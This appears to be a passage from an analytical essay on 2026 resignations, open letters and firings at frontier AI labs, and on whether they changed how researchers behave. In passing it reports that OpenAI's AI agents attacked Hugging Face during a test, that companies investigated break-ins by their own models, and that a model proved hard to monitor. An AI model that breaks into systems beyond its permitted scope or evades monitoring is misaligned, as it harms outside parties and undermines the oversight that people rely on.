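The researcher's post revealed no misconduct. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race cuts corners or skips steps in overseeing its models.

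Coxon's colleagues already knew most of the facts he described, so his resignation mainly showed them how seriously he took those facts. In his appeal to other researchers, he addressed the replacement argument by asking whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Unlike the biologists in 1974, he didn't name a practice that researchers should give up or a date by which to do so. Although CTech reports that he thinks a temporary ban on improving models may eventually be necessary, an individual researcher cannot impose one.

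Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest. Coxon left after four, weeks before he would have qualified in early November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*. By then Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, presumably the OpenAI shares he had kept. The pledge came too late to affect how people first read his post, but it counters the suspicion that he could still profit from the industry he had condemned.

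Sharma's resignation from the same company seven months earlier drew about 1 million views in two days, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. The difference could be due to their jobs, since Coxon had built the models and Sharma had worked on safeguards. It could also be due to the timing that Lichtenberg emphasises, because polls did not show the public turning against data centres until February and March 2026, just as Sharma left.

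The replies from Coxon's colleagues are better evidence of how researchers reacted than the number of views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system under control. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on cognitive oversight, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

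Marks's remark is directly relevant to pluralistic ignorance, because a junior researcher may have assumed that calm managers were untroubled. But that researcher could also conclude that worry is compatible with the job, if the most worried people in the company are its senior staff and they still come to work every day. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but disagreed about what a decent person should do. Colleagues who read both men learned that a well-informed objector might leave or stay.

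Hubinger, Marks and Benton all worked on safety, but doubts also came from the capabilities side of the industry. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he honestly wasn't sure (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026, relaying CNN). Clark did not resign, but model builders would have found his doubts harder to dismiss than a safety researcher's, and Coxon cannot have prompted them.

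### O'Callahan takes ten months

O'Callahan's blog describes an objection he held for a long time before acting on it. In November 2025 he wrote that he considered resigning almost every day. He believed that good outcomes depended on strong national and international regulation, and he encouraged colleagues to push for it or at least to weaken Google's resistance to it. He left a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill humanity, in an office reading area. At a social event he had a possible chance to raise the subject with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's most senior executives, but didn't take it and called himself "too much of a coward".

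Colleagues he spoke to on his tour often argued that others would do the work anyway, and that Google would probably do it better. He thought this argument carried less weight for a believer, because God would judge believers for their own part in speeding up AI. Bernard Williams held a similar view, but based it on integrity rather than God's judgment.

By September 2026 he had stopped expecting to achieve much from inside DeepMind. Infobae reports that he had considered trying to influence events there, but the effect did not seem significant and he could also have some influence from outside. In 2025 he had written that his work would probably increase AI capacity only over a relatively long period, but in his resignation letter he described his team's ultimate goal as making AI much cheaper and quicker to respond. The project may have changed in the ten months between the two statements,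 or he may have come to see it differently.

Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, while O'Callahan plans to keep working on debugging tools and to use AI agents himself. They also differed in how certain they sounded. O'Callahan considered the risk of disaster real but uncertain, and thought the uncertainty was alarming enough to make pursuing superintelligence in the near future irresponsible. He also defended other insiders, writing that he had seen no firm evidence that people were exaggerating the danger to raise share prices or keep out competitors, according to 凤凰网. Google declined to comment on his departure.

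He wrote that his resignation had "nothing to do with" the recent viral ones, so he and Coxon may have been responding separately to the same circumstances, like the people in Weber's example who all open their umbrellas when it rains, rather than starting a cascade. A third researcher, Irpan, had moved from robotics to safety within DeepMind in 2024, which let him stop one kind of capabilities work without resigning.

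### A letter that almost anyone could sign

Far more people have objected to the pace of AI without leaving. The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,100 signatories by Lichtenberg's count and more than 1,300 by Nolan's. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed. The blogger Zvi quotes her guess that this was about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier companies.

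Her guess implies a total workforce of between about 13,900 and 17,300. If 9 per cent of staff signed and were spread at random among teams of twelve, about 68 per cent of teams (1 − 0.91¹²) would have had at least one signatory. Asch's students resisted a majority far more often when they had one ally, so even heavily outnumbered signatories could have encouraged colleagues to speak. But signatories probably clustered in safety teams, and many teams that train models may have had none.

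The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and several of Anthropic's co-founders. An Anthropic researcher who signed was therefore agreeing publicly with her boss. This made signing safe, which helps explain why so many people signed, but it also made each signature weaker evidence that the signer would give anything up. Coxon's resignation was much stronger evidence, but it came from one person, whereas roughly a tenth of the workforce signed the letter.

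### What came before Coxon's post and what came after

The timeline takes the dates of the Hugging Face attack and of the training pause from OpenAI's own accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could Coxon's resignation have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's AI agents attack Hugging Face during a test | No |
| July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | No |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | No |
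| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model | No |
| 6 September | Pachocki says he favours voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules | No |
| 8 September | Clark voices doubts about the pace; Coxon resigns hours later | No |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on companies to slow down | Possibly |
| 12 and 14 September | Engels and Chughtai explain why they left DeepMind | It may explain the timing |
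| 25 September | O'Callahan resigns | He says not |
| By 30 September | OpenAI's president cancels a $25 million political donation | Possibly |
| By 19 November | OpenAI announces that it will admit some outside evaluators | Possibly |
| Early December | Amodei publishes a second essay and lists steps Anthropic has taken alone | Possibly |

The August pause resembles what the refusers wanted more than any other event on this list. Nolan writes that the companies took steps to pause training partly in response to the concern employees had expressed in July, which gives some credit to people who objected without leaving. But the companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models, which would have been a good reason to pause even if nobody had signed anything. OpenAI resumed its most ambitious training ten days after announcing the pause.

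Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's post, but it was not necessarily a response. Infobae reports that Amodei gave two concerns as his reasons, the speed of progress and the risks from swarms of AI agents. The second suggests that the Hugging Face attack influenced him. He had also signed the July letter, and Pachocki had published similar views two days before Coxon resigned, so senior people at both companies had already called for some form of slowdown by 8 September. Coxon may still have led Amodei to publish sooner or promise more.

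Several other executives backed the call, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia opposed it, and President Trump called the warnings a hoax. Researchers at Meta and Anthropic could therefore have formed opposite impressions of what their industry expected of them.

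The strongest sign that Coxon influenced other researchers comes from two people who had already left. Engels quit DeepMind's safety team around 22 August but did not explain why until 12 September, in a post on X. Chughtai had resigned over the summer and posted on 14 September, though 凤凰网 wrongly dated his post to August. He wrote that he "too" was extremely concerned. Both men had known about the Hugging Face attack for weeks before they posted, so it does not explain the timing. Coxon's post may have encouraged them by showing that people would listen. Amodei's essay could have done the same, at least for Chughtai, and some people who leave wait until they have settled into a new job before they speak publicly.

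If Coxon did prompt them, he turned two quiet departures into public objections but didn't cause either one. That still matters in Kuran's model, where people act on how much doubt they can see.

### Pressure on executives

Researchers who remain in their jobs may have had more influence on company policy than those who left. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and complicate their dealings with Washington. These researchers have power because they are scarce, and competition for the best of them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep such people.

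Curi reports, for example, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. OpenAI has since supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent auditing. One person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

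That person had an interest in blaming the researchers, and the employees had an interest in taking credit. OpenAI's spokesperson said its policy positions ultimately depend on what the company sees in its own technology and how fast it is advancing. People close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny after the safety incidents. Once some regulation looked inevitable, they had a commercial reason to help write it. OpenAI's support for a bill therefore doesn't show whether it acted for that reason or because its researchers had insisted.

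The Brockman donation is easier to connect with the researchers, because some of them had publicly objected to that particular group. But it is a change in how a company spends money on politics. None of Curi's examples involves a researcher turning down capabilities work, or a manager cancelling such work because staff refused to do it.

### Did researchers start to behave differently?

Press reports between the July letter and December 2026 name only four or five people who left over the pace of AI: Engels, Chughtai, Coxon, O'Callahan and possibly Benton. Financial Express listed Benton in late September among people who had recently left over safety, but he was still at Anthropic when he endorsed Coxon's account. Five people would be about one in 3,000 of the workforce implied by Wang's guess. Even if the true number were ten times higher because most left without giving a reason, it would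 be about one in 300.

Only two of the five had worked on capabilities, and one of those two denies that the other influenced him. This is well short of a cascade, but a slower change is still possible. An engineer who decided in September to refuse might wait for a bonus or a vesting date, or spend months looking for other work. Others may have decided never to apply to a frontier company, and no one has counted them.

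In December Fortune ran a headline beside Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell rival companies why they turned them down. After five such explanations, according to the headline, the other company "gets really sick of it". Amodei evidently believes that an employer learns more from a stated reason than from a polite refusal. But these recruits have chosen one frontier company over another. The method would put pressure on the whole industry only if candidates turned down all of these companies and told each one why.

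High pay is also inconclusive evidence that capabilities work has become shameful. Companies would have to offer more if it had, but competition among them for the same few hundred specialists also raises pay, and that competition began well before Coxon's post.

The companies' releases show no sign of restraint. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models and Google released two models called Hydrogen and Neon. Zvi, who follows these releases closely, wrote that capabilities were advancing "scary fast". He reports in *AI #196* that later that month OpenAI published figures showing how its pretraining had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. The figures measure perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. OpenAI suggested that the industry could use the measure to help pace development. Publishing it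 would let outsiders follow progress in the kind of work that Coxon gave up, but someone would still have to decide to slow that work.

No published account shows that researchers now expect one another to refrain from capabilities research, but staff do seem to talk more openly. When O'Callahan toured DeepMind's offices in 2025, nobody he met raised the dangers unprompted. A year later, Mikita Balesni wrote publicly that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The comparison is loose because the companies differ and safety researchers have always been the most outspoken. Still, people could apparently say these things in 2026 without expecting to lose their jobs.

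### What deters the next person

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

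OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a news site that had reported in September on how hard the model was to monitor. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given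 her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not finished removing it after she told them she no longer needed it and asked them to do so.

They also asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to place outside safety auditors within the company, to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. The research leader's memo said the company "strongly agreed". Zvi points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

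Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI says there was another breach of trust that the three did not mention, and it may have legal reasons for keeping the details private. Most of the outside commentators Zvi read believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there until 2024, says the company dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. That record makes the researchers' account easier to believe, but it does not show what they did with OpenAI's information.

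Dismissals like these can discourage people from speaking up even if OpenAI is telling the truth. An employee who doesn't know exactly which rule her colleagues broke can't be sure of avoiding it, so she may decide that it is safer to say nothing to outsiders and less to colleagues. The three wrote that current staff had become afraid to speak up, and Zvi noticed that nobody then at OpenAI had commented publicly on the case. They might have been silent out of fear, or out of ordinary caution while their employer was in a legal dispute.

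OpenAI also lost three people who resembled the committed players in the naming game. They had objected in public while keeping their jobs, and had gone on meeting colleagues who might have agreed with them. A former employee, Pamela Mishkin, responded by urging staff at every AI company to think carefully about what they work on. She joked that it was a great time to slow down and "take a long lunch". Almost anyone could refuse by working more slowly, but colleagues would find it nearly impossible to tell this from an ordinary break.

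Money deters people less visibly. Axios notes that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares. An objector who is two months from a vesting date can avoid a large loss by waiting, but during that time she continues to improve the models and says nothing. If she leaves the day after her shares vest, her colleagues may think she has simply collected her money. Coxon avoided that suspicion, but at a financial cost that few of them would want to bear.

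Some companies have also been able to penalise departing employees financially for speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose vested shares as a result. After press reports about these agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former employees from the agreements. 不懂经, drawing on New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, writes that companies may still require departing employees to sign such an agreement to keep vested shares.

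An agreement of this kind pays people to leave quietly, so someone who would otherwise have objected publicly appears to have just changed jobs. If 20 people at a company resign over the risks and 16 of them sign, those who remain hear from only four. They also can't know how many of the other people who left did so over the risks, since the agreement may stop former colleagues from explaining even when asked.

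The three former OpenAI employees had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out external auditors, but it had not done so by the end of the year. Zvi's *AI #197* describes OpenAI as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". But evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look, and Korbak's account of what happened to him may make the next employee whose job is to talk to METR less open.
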